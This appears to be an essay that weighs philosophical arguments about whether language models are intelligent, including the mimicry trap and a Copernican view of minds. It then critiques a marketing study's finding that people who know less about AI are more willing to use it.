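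*The Illusion of AGI* also traces the argument in *Nature* to functionalism, which it describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. That description fits behaviourism better. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, including other mental states. A functionalist can deny that Block's table thinks, because nothing inside the table has the causes and effects that beliefs and reasoning have in a person.

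Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects the inference altogether. He first objects to the definition, which explains intelligence by "cognitive" tasks. This is circular if cognitive tasks are the ones that need intelligence. He also thinks the definition is too broad, like defining gold as a yellow metal, which would let a miner "prove" that his pyrite was gold. Feser holds that skill in mathematics or language results from intelligence but does not constitute it. For him, intelligence is essentially the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

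The comparison with gold shows that a test can be too easy, but that is no reason to stop testing. People use better tests to tell gold from pyrite, and one might likewise look for better tests of whether a model forms abstract concepts. Feser thinks there is no need, because we already know that computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meaning. He compares them to stage magicians such as Penn and Teller, whose methods could not produce real magic even if magic existed. He says it would be silly to offer "they are only simulating magic" as the best explanation of the evidence, because it is a "simple and straightforward conceptual point" about their methods.

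The comparison works for magic because the word "magic" excludes ordinary means, so explaining a feat as sleight of hand shows that it wasn't magic. Most words for what things do don't exclude ordinary means. Explaining how enzymes break down starch, for example, does not show that the gut only simulates digestion. If "intelligence" did exclude ordinary means, nobody whose thinking had an ordinary explanation could be intelligent, including people whose thinking neuroscience might one day explain. If it doesn't, Feser needs a separate reason to think that this particular mechanism cannot produce intelligence.

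Feser also argues that computers respond only to physical properties, not to meanings as such. But the same is true of neurons, which respond to voltages and chemicals. Unless thought involves something beyond the brain's physical activity, the argument applies to people too. One of Feser's commenters asks how children come to understand meaning, given that they learn language from sounds, gestures and other physical events. Readers who already believe that the intellect is not physical have an answer, but others will want an argument for that belief before they accept Feser's argument about computers.

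A February 2026 blog post, *Turing cycles*, objects that intelligence may not have the single essence Feser looks for. It argues that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term that brings to mind the robots of science fiction. It calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to their title question may be yes in one sense and no in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also reject a single scale of intelligence and expect AI to combine superhuman with subhuman abilities. If they are right, learning how a model works may reasonably lower one's opinion of some of its abilities without changing one's opinion of others. For instance, learning that a model receives words in chunks is a reason to distrust its spelling but not its proofs.

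### "It is just X"

A description of a system's smallest operations does not settle what the whole system can do. Many people who disagree say that a language model is *just* a next-token predictor. Gilestro replies in *The Mimicry Trap* that a brain is, in the same sense, just a collection of cells passing on electrical and chemical signals. No single neuron reasons, but nobody concludes from this that people don't reason.

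This reply is correct, but some dismissals based on mechanism are still fair. "It just fits your sentence into a template" was a fair thing to say about ELIZA, and "it just looks up the answer" is fair about Block's table, because each description fully accounts for the performance. Anyone who followed the template rules would produce ELIZA's side of the conversation.

"It just predicts the next token" does not explain a language model's performance. A program that counts which word most often follows the last two words also predicts the next token, but it produces only a few plausible phrases before becoming incoherent, whereas a language model can write a working program. Since both predict the next token, that can't explain the difference between them. The explanation has to come from how the model computes its probabilities, which the phrase does not describe. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote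 the *Nature* article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

One way to test a claim that a system is just X is to ask whether something that did only X would perform as well. If it would, the explanation shows that the performance needed less than it seemed to. If it would not, the explanation is incomplete, and whatever it leaves out might be intelligence.

### The mimicry trap

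Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, thinks many sceptics have made their position immune to evidence. He calls the pattern the mimicry trap. Someone is committed in advance to the view that a certain kind of being cannot have some ability. When the being does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, the person reclassifies it as imitation to keep the original view.

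One of Gilestro's examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry as a teenager. In 1772 eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her to find out whether she could have written it, and attested that she had. Thomas Jefferson still held that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the arguments, not the wrongs.

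Another example comes from Gilestro's own field. Bumblebees that had watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for sugar rolled whichever ball was nearest, even when the demonstrator had moved a different one, so they were not simply copying it. He says sceptics have responded to results like this by insisting that insects have only reflexes.

He asks sceptics to take what he calls the concession test, which is to say in advance what a model would have to do before they agreed that it was no longer mimicking intelligence. The answer must be measurable, and the same result would have to count as evidence of intelligence in a human or an animal. His reasoning follows from the formula for updating odds. If the missing ingredient, often called "real" understanding, makes no observable difference, then any evidence is equally likely with or without it. The ratio of those two probabilities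 is always 1, so no discovery can change the odds.

The argument works against some influential claims, including one by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. On Gilestro's reconstruction, Floridi argues that intelligence requires working with meanings, that language models work only with the statistical form of text, and that they therefore have no intelligence. If every success by a model counts only as evidence that statistics can do more than expected, the second premise is a stipulation, and no experiment can test the conclusion.

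Feser could accept that his view is untestable and still hold that it is true, since he says it is a conceptual point and not an explanation of evidence. But then he cannot also treat models' mistakes as evidence, as he seems to do when he writes that they reveal a lack of understanding. He says that removing the mistakes yields only "a more convincing simulation", and if success doesn't count as evidence that models understand, mistakes can't count as evidence that they don't.

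Gilestro's criticism also covers people who did name a test. He says that Floridi specifies no observation that would count against him "anywhere in the corpus", yet he reports that Floridi's 2023 paper cited models' brittleness, their mistakes in simple mathematics and their inability to pass the Turing test. Those failures are observable, and models have since improved on several of them. Gilestro could fairly complain that Floridi should have changed his mind or explained why those failures were never essential to his argument.

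In Gilestro's summary of an experiment by Loru and colleagues, six models rated the credibility of news sources and agreed with expert ratings 85–97% of the time, while untrained people did no better than chance. Loru and colleagues nevertheless described the models' judgement as an illusion of knowledge, because the models relied on associations between words. Gilestro is right that it is odd to call the better performance an illusion, but he is wrong to mark the study as unfalsifiable. As with the skin-lesion network, a high score does not show which clues the models used, but one could test this by rewriting a reliable outlet's articles in the style of an unreliable one and seeing whether the ratings fall.

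Other critics pass the concession test more easily. A commenter on Leiter Reports says that the statistician Gary Smith asked current models to draw a possum with its body parts labelled. They drew the possum well but put the labels in the wrong places, so that "ear" might be next to a foot. Someone replied that this was an engineering problem that developers would probably solve within one to three years. If they do, Smith's example will no longer support his view, as it should not. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cites studies in which AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job. Those studies date from 2023, and models have since become much better at long tasks, but Marcus is using a standard that models could meet.

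The harder case is a standard that no performance could meet. When another commenter asked Maudlin whether good enough results alone could ever convince him, he answered, "No, of course not", and pointed to the lookup table. Gilestro sees a conclusion that follows from what something is, whatever it does, as a sign of the trap. But most people who deny that Block's table is intelligent do so because of what it is, and they are not being dogmatic, because they have examined how it works and found no reasoning there. A standard can ignore performance and still be scientific if examining the mechanism could show that something meets it.

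Gilestro partly accepts this view, since he wants evidence about mechanism to count alongside evidence about behaviour. Maudlin admits that we don't understand how people produce intelligent behaviour, so he can't yet say what researchers should look for inside a machine to tell whether it works in an "appropriately similar" way. This leaves them little to test for now, though his standard is testable in principle.

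The same demand applies to those who think language models are intelligent. Gilestro defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly in many environments, especially new ones, and he counts conversation, code and mathematics as different environments. A sceptic could say that they are all one environment, made of text. To avoid settling the question by definition, Gilestro suggests asking which failures would justify no longer calling a model intelligent. Breadth is half of Chen and colleagues' definition, so for them an obvious example would be a model doing well on familiar kinds of problem but failing on every unfamiliar kind.

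## The Copernican view: human intelligence as one kind among several

Chen and colleagues took human beings as their clear case of general intelligence and asked whether language models come close enough. Defenders of the Copernican view don't want human intelligence to be the standard. Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and Tao set out this view in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* in March 2026, three months after Tao's post on artificial general cleverness.

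Klowden and Tao arrive at the Copernican view by imagining a future in which AI systems have overcome their weaknesses and match or exceed human experts "in all practical dimensions". People could then no longer defend the value of human thought by pointing to the machines' mistakes. Klowden and Tao describe three possible responses and reject them all.

One response is to retreat into technique. A mathematician can treat mathematics as the manipulation of symbols by exact rules, a physicist can "shut up and calculate", and an illustrator can deliver what the client ordered without asking whether it is any good. If only the specification matters, it makes no difference whether a person or a machine did the work. But a mathematician can't learn from a specification which questions are worth pursuing, and a teacher can't learn from one how to interest the next generation of students.

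People could instead give human thought a permanent special status, so that no machine ever counts as truly understanding anything. Klowden and Tao compare this to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone claims that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge, hears of one who does, and replies that he is no *true* Scotsman. They also argue that people are unreliable and uneven too, and sometimes succeed by rote or by a lucky association of words, but that observers judge machines much more harshly for the same things.

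They warn that this position could turn into a "god of the gaps". The phrase comes from theology, where it describes crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained, so that every discovery leaves less to credit to God. Similarly, someone who thinks that people are special because of what machines can't yet do has fewer grounds for thinking so whenever machines improve.

The warning applies to people who rely on such a list. Feser does not, because he thinks machines could never understand anything, however well they performed. But he then has to answer Gilestro's complaint that no evidence could change his mind. The list could also shrink without disappearing. Klowden and Tao suggest that the ability to explain and defend the creative process behind a proof or an artwork still distinguishes people from AI, though they wonder whether they would have to revise the standard again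 if a machine managed that too.

The remaining response is that AI will soon supersede every human cognitive ability, so there is no point in discussing what human thought contributes. Some enthusiasts add that thinking is a chore and people should automate it as quickly as possible. Klowden and Tao worry that people who stopped exercising their minds would lose the ability to monitor, or even understand, the systems that ran their civilisation. They admit that all three positions are extremes and point out that chess fits none of them. Grandmasters have been unable to beat the best engines for decades, yet people still play, and they use the engines to train and explore new ideas.

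### Other planets

In the old cosmology, the Earth stood still at the centre of the universe and differed in kind from everything in the heavens. Astronomers gradually found that the Earth orbits the Sun, the Sun orbits the centre of the galaxy, and the universe has no centre. Klowden and Tao think people have treated human intelligence as the centre of a cognitive universe and are now "discovering (or creating)" other planets. They suggest that people stop arguing about which planet is the centre and accept that human and artificial intelligence belong to the same basic category, despite their many differences.

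This view doesn't require people to care less about themselves. The laws of physics don't favour the Earth, but that is no reason to stop putting the Earth's problems first, and the inhabitants of another planet could reasonably put theirs first. A parent can love her own child best without believing him the most important child in the world. Someone could therefore accept that machines are intelligent and still want universities to train human mathematicians.

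The Copernican view doesn't treat human thinking as the standard, so learning that a model works differently from people doesn't by itself show that the model is defective. An explanation of how a model works can also lower someone's opinion of people. Klowden and Tao suspect that some human abilities are not much more sophisticated than the algorithms that imitate them, so a reader who learns how a model writes a passable sonnet might end up less impressed by passable sonnets. Tao told Patel that our assessment of which tasks require intelligence has to be "reordered quite a bit".

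### Can Tao hold both views?

In December 2025 Tao wrote that results obtained by ad hoc means do not come from true intelligence. By March 2026 he and Klowden were comparing AI systems to other planets of intelligence. He expressed both views in his conversation with Patel, so he had not simply changed his mind. He said that people were seeing "very different types of intelligence out there", and later in the conversation that AI tools lacked the cumulative way of working he associated with intelligence.

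Klowden and Tao introduce the Copernican passage as being about the distant future, but they then write that people are finding the other planets in their analogy now. Elsewhere in the paper, they say they would still hesitate to describe AI's help with deep conjectures as "genuinely intelligent thought".

The two views are consistent if "intelligence" has a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, it means the ability to solve a wide range of hard problems, which both people and models have. In the narrow sense, it means building on partial progress, which the tools of the time did badly.

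The word "true" in Tao's December post is harder to defend. It implies that the human way of working is the real thing and any other is a substitute, a ranking that he and Klowden want people to give up. He had also listed fallibility and chance among the marks of mere cleverness, whereas the later paper treats unreliability and lucky guesses as common to people and machines. He can still hold that the tools failed to build on partial progress, since the Copernican view allows for such differences between kinds of intelligence.

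### Blows to human pride

Freud (1920), in *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis*, the English version of a 1917 essay, listed three blows that science had dealt to humanity's self-love. Copernicus showed that humans did not occupy the central position they had regarded as a sign of their dominance. Darwin showed that humans were descended from other animals. Freud thought that psychoanalysis had dealt the most painful blow, by teaching that much of the mind is unconscious and that the ego "is not master in its own house".

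Freud wrote that people disliked his theory because of an obstacle of feeling, not of understanding, and that it was no wonder the ego refused to believe in psychoanalysis. This argument is risky because it treats disagreement as a symptom. False theories can hurt people's pride too, so hurt pride is not evidence that a theory is true.

Luciano Floridi later added a fourth revolution, which he associated with Turing. He argued that computers ended people's unique position as processors of information. Floridi also denies that language models are intelligent, so he evidently thinks people can lose a central place to machines without intelligence.

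Mikhail Belkin, who co-wrote the *Nature* commentary, explained to Johnson why the topic is so emotional. Copernicus had displaced humans from the centre of the universe and Darwin from a privileged place in nature, he said, and people now face the prospect of "more kinds of minds than we had previously entertained". The commentary's case for machine intelligence rests on its tiers of evidence and does not depend on the comparison with Copernicus.

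Klowden and Tao leave out Freud and add an example from mathematics. For about two thousand years, Euclid's geometry seemed to be the only possible one. Then mathematicians worked out others, in which the angles of a triangle can add up to more or less than 180 degrees. These turned out to be just as consistent, and hardly anyone felt humiliated by them. In one respect this is a better comparison for AI, because mathematicians made the new geometries by changing one of Euclid's assumptions, and the results are still geometries.

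### Was the centre a place of honour?

Freud's version depends on people having been proud to live at the centre of the universe. The literary scholar Dennis Danielson thinks this is a myth. In *The Great Copernican Cliché* (2001), he complained that school science books confuse the belief that the Earth is at the centre with the belief that human beings matter most.

*The Copernican myths* (Singham, 2007) summarises Danielson's case. In Aristotle's physics, heavy matter falls towards the centre of the universe, so the Earth is there because it is heavy, not because it is important. Medieval writers thought of the centre as the lowest place, where filth collected, and Dante put hell at the Earth's core. Heaven was up, so Copernicus raised people's status when he moved the Earth into the sky.

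Copernicus had also moved the Sun, with its divine associations, to what was considered the lowest place in the universe. Danielson (2009), in *The Copernican Demotion of Humans*, describes how he and his followers tried to improve the centre's reputation. Singham thinks the story that Copernicus demoted humans probably dates from around 1650. By then most astronomers had accepted that the Sun was at the centre, so the centre came to seem a privileged place, and people assumed it always had. Danielson adds that the story flatters modern people by letting them feel superior to ancestors who supposedly thought too much of themselves.

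Azaroff (2008), in *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model*, replied that Singham had left out facts that support the popular account. Copernicus's theory did upset people, though perhaps not for Freud's reason. Singham himself quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn on how disturbing a moving Earth was for Christians who took it seriously. For example, if there were people on other planets, Christians would have to explain how those people could be descended from Adam and Eve.

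Klowden and Tao's argument holds up against most of this criticism, because it only requires that people once thought the Earth was different in kind from the heavens, which they did. Danielson and Graney (2014) write in *The Case Against Copernicus* that astronomers since Aristotle had believed stars and planets were made of a special substance, not found on Earth, which naturally moved in circles. Copernicus made the Earth one of the planets. This history supports the idea of a shared category better than the idea of wounded pride, and it suggests that joining a larger category need not be a demotion.

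### What changed astronomers' minds

Modesty did not lead astronomers to accept a moving Earth. Danielson and Graney report that by 1600, 57 years after Copernicus published his theory, no more than a dozen serious astronomers had given up the stationary Earth. The theory did not make better predictions than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system. Tao told Patel that it was simpler but much less accurate. Kuhn thought that it was about as accurate and hardly any simpler, since both systems used more than thirty circles.

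The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had a strong objection to it. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Nobody could detect a shift, so the stars had to be extremely far away. But they also seemed to have a measurable width, and anything that looks wide from so far away must be enormous. For small angles,

width of star / width of Earth's orbit = apparent width of star / apparent yearly shift of star

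where both quantities on the right are angles. If a star looked about as wide as the smallest shift that Brahe could have noticed, it had to be at least about as wide as the Earth's whole orbit. Telescopes did not help. They made the stars look smaller, but they would also have revealed smaller shifts, so the ratio remained about as large. Some Copernicans answered that God could make stars as big as he liked. In fact the apparent widths are an illusion, caused by the way light waves pass through a round opening such as the pupil, and nobody fully explained this until the nineteenth century.

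Brahe proposed a compromise in which the planets go round the Sun while the Sun goes round the Earth. For the planets, it made the same predictions as Copernicus's system. Galileo's telescope observations showed that Venus circles the Sun, which refuted Ptolemy's system but not Brahe's. Singham credits Newton with settling the question. Kepler had replaced the circles with ellipses, and Newton then explained the motion of the Earth, the planets and falling stones with the same laws. The first convincing measurement of a star's yearly shift came only in 1838, long after most scientists had made up their minds.

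Models have proved theorems that nobody had proved before. These proofs are AI's counterpart to Galileo's observations. They refute the claim that models can only repeat what people have written, but they do not refute a compromise like Tao's, on which machines can do more and more of what intelligent people do by cleverness alone. AI does not yet have a counterpart to Newton's laws, which would be a generally accepted theory that explains human and machine problem-solving by the same principles and predicts which problems each will find hard. Such a theory would help decide between Tao's compromise and the Copernican view. For now, sceptics are in roughly Brahe's position. They may be wrong, but comparing them to people who believed in a stationary Earth does not answer their objections.

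### Planets made from human writing

Engineers built language models and trained them on human writing, whereas nobody built Jupiter, let alone made it resemble the Earth. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, explain why this kind of difference matters. They write about consciousness, but part of their argument also applies to intelligence.

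The Copernican argument about aliens starts from the supposition that creatures capable of complex communication, cooperation and pursuit of goals have evolved at least a thousand times in the observable universe. If humans were the only conscious ones, we would be inexplicably lucky, as if we happened to live at the exact centre of the universe. So we should assume that such aliens are conscious unless we have a particular reason to doubt it.

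Mimicry is a reason for doubt. In the standard example, the viceroy butterfly looks like the toxic monarch, and predators avoid it because they associate the monarch's colouring with poison. The viceroy has this colouring because the resemblance deters predators, so the colouring is not good evidence that the viceroy is toxic. It might still be toxic, but one would have to check.

Schwitzgebel and Pober think language models are mimics in this sense, because a model in the first stage of training learns only to match human text. If the world were different but the text were the same, the model would give the same answers. A correct answer alone therefore does not show that the model knows the fact, as in Shanahan's example of Burundi.

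A thousand language models trained on much the same human writing are also closer to a single case in which a mind might have arisen than to the thousand separate cases that a thousand alien species would provide. Because the writing is human, even that single case is not independent of human beings.

The argument applies to intelligence more in some tasks than in others, as Maudlin's objection did, because imitation explains a pleasant conversation better than it explains a new proof. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that models are no longer pure mimics once developers reward them for correct answers, although they think imitation is still at the core. They also accept that a mimic might acquire the feature it imitates because that is the easiest way to imitate it. For example, the obvious way to act reliably as if you have a long-term memory is to have one. It is easier to believe that a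 mimic could acquire intelligence than consciousness, since people recognise intelligence largely by what it achieves.

A different worry is that a language model may not be a separate kind of intelligence. Klowden and Tao themselves call AI a "natural evolution of human tools", and a tool is not another kind of intelligence, though they expect people's relationship with AI to develop from using a tool to working with a collaborator. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), by contrast, describes AI as always a relationship in which people seem to hand some of their thinking over to a machine but remain essential. It also argues that some parts of cognition, such as the human practice of science, are impossible to automate. This account fits a person who uses a chatbot to tidy up her prose, but it fits less well when a model works alone for hours and solves a problem that its user could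 not have solved.

### Removing a presumption

The comparison with Copernicus can remove the presumption that only human beings can be intelligent. Someone who is certain of this starts with zero probability that a machine is intelligent, and no evidence can raise it, not even a machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Past mistakes about humanity's place in nature are a good reason to start with a probability above zero.

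The Copernican comparison cannot show that a particular model is intelligent. Knowing that the Earth is one planet among many does not tell an astronomer which lights in the sky are planets, and most of them are stars. Schwitzgebel and Pober joke that unrestrained Copernican reasoning would make it surprising that there are not more ten-fingered boulders. Klowden and Tao define AI broadly enough to include chess engines, but their analogy does not settle whether a chess engine is another kind of intelligence or just a good calculator.

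Human intelligence could be one kind among several even if no machine were intelligent. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) argues that, apart from complex language, it is not qualitatively different from the intelligence of many animals. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools for catching insects. Chimpanzees improve their tools step by step, sometimes before using them, which suggests they have the finished shape in mind.

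Pothos and Widdows think that the greatest human achievements depend on language together with invention, complex inference, a body and self-awareness. In their view, the chatbots of 2025 lacked a body and, apparently, self-awareness. They based their list of requirements on symphonies and scientific theories, so it shows what people needed to produce them. A Copernican would ask whether another kind of intelligence needs the same things.

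### Too different to compare?

Some critics think human and artificial systems are too different to compare in this way. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) argues that comparing AI with individual intelligence misses something essential about human intelligence. Pothos and Widdows give one possible reason, which is that even simple parts of human life depend on a "community of knowledge", in which people rely on what others know. A model learns from the written record of many such communities, so it is odd to compare its exam results with one person's.

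Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that crediting a model with general intelligence is a category mistake, however capable the model becomes. When a person makes a claim, other people can ask for her reasons, hold her to what she said and trust her less if she was wrong. When a model produces a sentence, people judge whether it is correct and take responsibility for using it. Fenoglio argues that taking part in this practice depends on standing, not ability, much as knowing the law perfectly does not make someone a judge. No test of ability could therefore show that a model takes part, although Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might give AI systems that standing.

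An example from Klowden and Tao lends this some support. Fermat's last theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in natural numbers when *n* is greater than 2. If the natural numbers include 0, this is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A model could therefore "disprove" the theorem, and a proof checker would confirm every step. A person or another model would still have to point out that Fermat meant numbers from 1 upwards, and even the model would be appealing to what people meant.

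Even so, accountability seems to be a requirement for being a responsible speaker, not for being intelligent. People call a crow intelligent when it makes a hook to reach an insect, even though it doesn't have to justify its actions to anyone. If it is wrong to call a language model intelligent, the reason must be something other than its lack of accountability.

Klowden and Tao can agree that no single scale can measure intelligence. Planets differ in mass, temperature and chemistry, and astronomers study them together without ranking them. People and models can likewise share a category without anyone deciding how much knowledge of obscure papers makes up for forgetting last month's failed attempt. But sharing a category does mean asking some of the same questions about both, such as how well they cope with an unfamiliar problem and whether they notice when they are wrong.

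## What people who know more about AI think of it

The three views concern what an explanation *should* do to someone's opinion of a machine. To investigate what knowledge actually does, researchers can test how much people know about AI and then ask what they think of it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) did this in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, published in the Journal of Marketing. They mainly studied how AI literacy (objective knowledge of AI) relates to AI receptivity (willingness to use it).

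They first asked four groups of people to predict whether those who know more about AI want to use it more or less. Between 64% and 74% of each group predicted more, and at most 19% predicted less. The researchers also asked 36 executives at a large European insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products, and all 36 chose the more knowledgeable ones.

The seven studies that followed mostly found the opposite.

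### What the quizzes measured

For the first quiz, Tully and colleagues wrote 47 questions based on research and teaching materials about AI, algorithms and digital literacy. They dropped any that data scientists, programmers or ChatGPT flagged as irrelevant, too easy, too hard or ambiguous, which left 25. For the second quiz, they took a published list of 17 skills that make up AI literacy, had Claude and ChatGPT each write a question for every skill, and kept one per skill.

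Some of the questions are about how AI works, such as what training data is for. Others are about where not to store passwords, who may see a patient's health records under US law, or whether an algorithm is responsible for what you type in a message to a friend. No question tests whether people know how a language model produces an answer. A high score therefore shows general familiarity with AI and computing, but not that someone has seen the rules behind a particular program, as Weizenbaum's readers had.

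A few of the answers scored as correct on the 17-question quiz are debatable. For "In which area does AI typically excel?", the correct answer is pattern recognition, and creativity counts as wrong. Someone who admires AI's poems might choose creativity, lose a point, and later say they would happily let AI write a song. The question mixes an opinion about AI into a measure of knowledge, though one question can't account for the whole result.

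### Seven studies

| Study | Participants | Measure of literacy | Measure of receptivity | Change per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Index of AI talent | Percentage agreeing with four statements about AI | −8.80 per unit of log index |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | 25 questions | Using a chatbot for written assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | 17 questions | Use of AI tools in the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 |
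| 4 | 1,006 US adults | 25 questions | Preferring AI to a person for 5 tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | 17 questions | Agreement with the statements from Study 1 (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | 25 questions | Preferring AI to a person for 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | 17 questions | Preferring AI to a person for 10 tasks (1–7) | −0.12 or +0.08, depending on the tasks |

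The comparison of countries used existing data. The literacy index combines measures such as the number of people with AI-related job titles, programming activity and online coursework. Receptivity is the average percentage of people who agreed with statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make my life easier". Because the index is on a logarithmic scale, a coefficient of −8.80 means that a doubling of a country's score is associated with receptivity about 6 percentage points lower (8.80 × ln 2).

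Richer countries have more AI specialists, and their citizens may be warier of AI for other reasons. Tully and colleagues therefore adjusted for the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. The coefficient on the specialist index shrank to −5.27, which means that doubling the number on that index went with a fall of under 4 points in receptivity to AI. The coefficient was −5.85 when they entered the three components separately, and adding economic and population growth hardly changed it. The link remained, but the first adjustment reduced it by about 40%, and 27 countries is a small sample for a model with several controls. The index also counts specialists, so it is a poor measure of what ordinary citizens know. The receptivity data come from a survey in November and December 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

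The students in Study 2 read a report that ChatGPT had written and then rated how they would use such a tool for four assignments, including a poem about falling in love in Venice. The scale ran from not using it at all to submitting its text unchanged. Ten more correct answers on the quiz were associated with a rating half a point lower. But 41.9% of the students failed a check on whether they were reading the questions, and failing was correlated with quiz scores. The researchers had planned to exclude these students but kept them in the main analysis, and they report that the result is still significant without them. Students who write well also need less help, and some may have scruples about handing in a machine's work, but the study didn't measure writing ability or scruples.

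Study 3 addressed some rival explanations. People who knew more about AI also tended to know more about history, biology, geography and literature (a fairly strong correlation of 0.51), and they were keener on new technology in general. Adjusting for these differences, along with gender and desire for autonomy, made the negative link between AI literacy and use slightly stronger (−0.11).

### The explanation from magic

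Tully and colleagues think people who know little about AI are more willing to use it because it seems magical to them. When AI predicts how funny a joke is, for example, they may assume it has a sense of humour. Someone who knows about pattern matching can explain the prediction without assuming this.

In Study 4, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", including one that compared a look at AI's inner workings to a magic show. Each extra correct answer went with a rating of perceived magic 0.09 lower on a seven-point scale. The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a link runs through a third measure. It multiplies two numbers:

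indirect link = change in magic per correct answer × change in receptivity per point of magic, at the same quiz score

Magic accounted for between −0.01 and −0.03 per correct answer of the total link of −0.10 between literacy and receptivity, or somewhere between a tenth and a third of it. In Study 5, the path ran from literacy through magic and then awe to receptivity. The effect along this path was between −0.02 and −0.05, which could account for all of that study's much weaker link.

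Neither analysis shows that seeing AI as magical makes people more willing to use it. The results would be the same if, for instance, people who already like AI described it in grander terms. In one study in the paper's appendix, researchers tried to change how people thought about AI by describing AI music to some as "enchanting and magical" and to others as "practical and efficient". They then asked all 1,032 participants whether they would use AI to write a song for a friend's birthday. If seeing AI as magical explains the link between literacy and willingness, literacy should matter more in the first group. It seemed to matter slightly more, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

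Comparing tasks gives better support. The 26 tasks in Study 6 differed in how far they seemed to need distinctly human traits, such as a sense of humour, rather than traits people share with AI, such as logic. The link between literacy and receptivity was weaker for tasks that seemed less human. In Study 7, the researchers used Claude to write pairs of tasks from the same field. One participant might rate writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, and another might rate checking its facts. Other pairs contrasted end-of-life counselling with analysing medical test results, and inventing a fusion dish with scaling up a recipe for 75 to 100 people.

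Ten more correct answers were associated with a preference for AI that was 1.2 points lower for tasks that needed human traits and 0.8 points higher for other tasks. The people who had predicted that knowledge makes AI more attractive were therefore right about fact-checking but wrong about opinion pieces. The magic explanation predicts this result, but a simpler explanation is that people who know about AI may have a better idea of what it is good at and want to use it for that.

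### Less awe, more ability

Study 5 is the most relevant to demystification because it measured several judgements at once, all on seven-point scales. The next table shows the differences in ratings that the coefficients predict when one person gives ten more correct answers out of 17 than another, and when one person gives 2.28 more, which is one standard deviation.

| Rating (1–7) | Per correct answer | Ten more correct answers | One standard deviation more |
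|---|---|---|---|
| Receptivity to AI | −0.04 | −0.4 | −0.09 |
| AI seems magical | −0.13 | −1.3 | −0.30 |
| AI inspires awe | −0.14 | −1.4 | −0.32 |
| AI is capable | +0.07 | +0.7 | +0.16 |
| Fear of AI's effect on humanity | −0.09 | −0.9 | −0.21 |

A gap of ten correct answers is extreme. The average score was 12.55, so such a gap might separate someone who got 5 right from someone who got 15. The last column uses a gap closer to the one between two ordinary participants, and all the differences there are small.

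The directions of these differences matter more than their sizes. People who knew more about AI rated it as more capable, though they found it less magical and felt less awe. People with low scores were more willing to use AI, although they thought it less capable and feared it more. This pattern resembles what Tao said about magic tricks, that awe can turn into technical respect. It fits badly with the idea that people who know more simply dismiss AI as a curiosity.

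The evidence that people who know more about AI rate it as more capable is weaker than the evidence that they feel less awe at it. Knowledge went with higher ratings of ability in one sample, but the seven tasks those participants rated included driving a car and piloting a plane. Someone who follows AI is more likely to have heard of driverless cars, but may not know how AI works. When Tully and colleagues asked another 203 people about the 26 tasks from Study 6, knowledge made no clear difference, as ten more correct answers on the longer quiz predicted ratings anywhere from 0.2 points lower to 0.4 points higher.

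The researchers did not ask participants in any study whether AI was intelligent, or whether it had a sense of humour, feelings or beliefs. They theorise that people with low scores credit AI with such things, but they did not test this directly. A defender of Tao's view could accept every result, since someone who learns more about AI might rate it as more capable and still call it merely clever.

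### What else could produce these results

The researchers measured AI literacy but did not change it. They explain that teaching people about AI takes time and motivation, and they recommend that future studies test its effects. Until researchers teach some people about AI and not others, some other difference between people who know more and people who know less might explain why they judge AI differently.

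Education is an obvious possible confounder. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) tested a different quiz and found that people with degrees scored 31.0 on average and people without scored 26.9, a gap of more than half a standard deviation. Tully and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge in one study and for basic demographics in others, but the demographic questions they list do not include education.

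Careless answering could also produce much of the pattern. Twenty of the questions on the longer quiz have four options and five have two, so someone who clicks at random will get about 20/4 + 5/2 = 7.5 right. In Study 4, a participant one standard deviation below the average got about 8.5. Random clicking also gives ratings near the middle of every scale. In Study 3, average use of AI was only about 1.8 on the five-point scale, so a random clicker, who would average 3, would look like someone who knows little about AI but uses it a lot. Random clicking could also produce the reversal in Study 7, if attentive people rated AI below the midpoint for end-of-life counselling and above it for managing hotel bookings.

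Careless answers are common in online surveys. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer to every item in more than one block of questions, but they relaxed the rule because it would have removed about three quarters of their participants. Tully and colleagues screened people with attention checks, and in Study 6 they also removed those who admitted to answering at random. Carelessness probably doesn't explain everything, but an attention check such as 12 − 4 will not catch someone who answers it and then stops reading.

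### Studies where knowledge goes with approval

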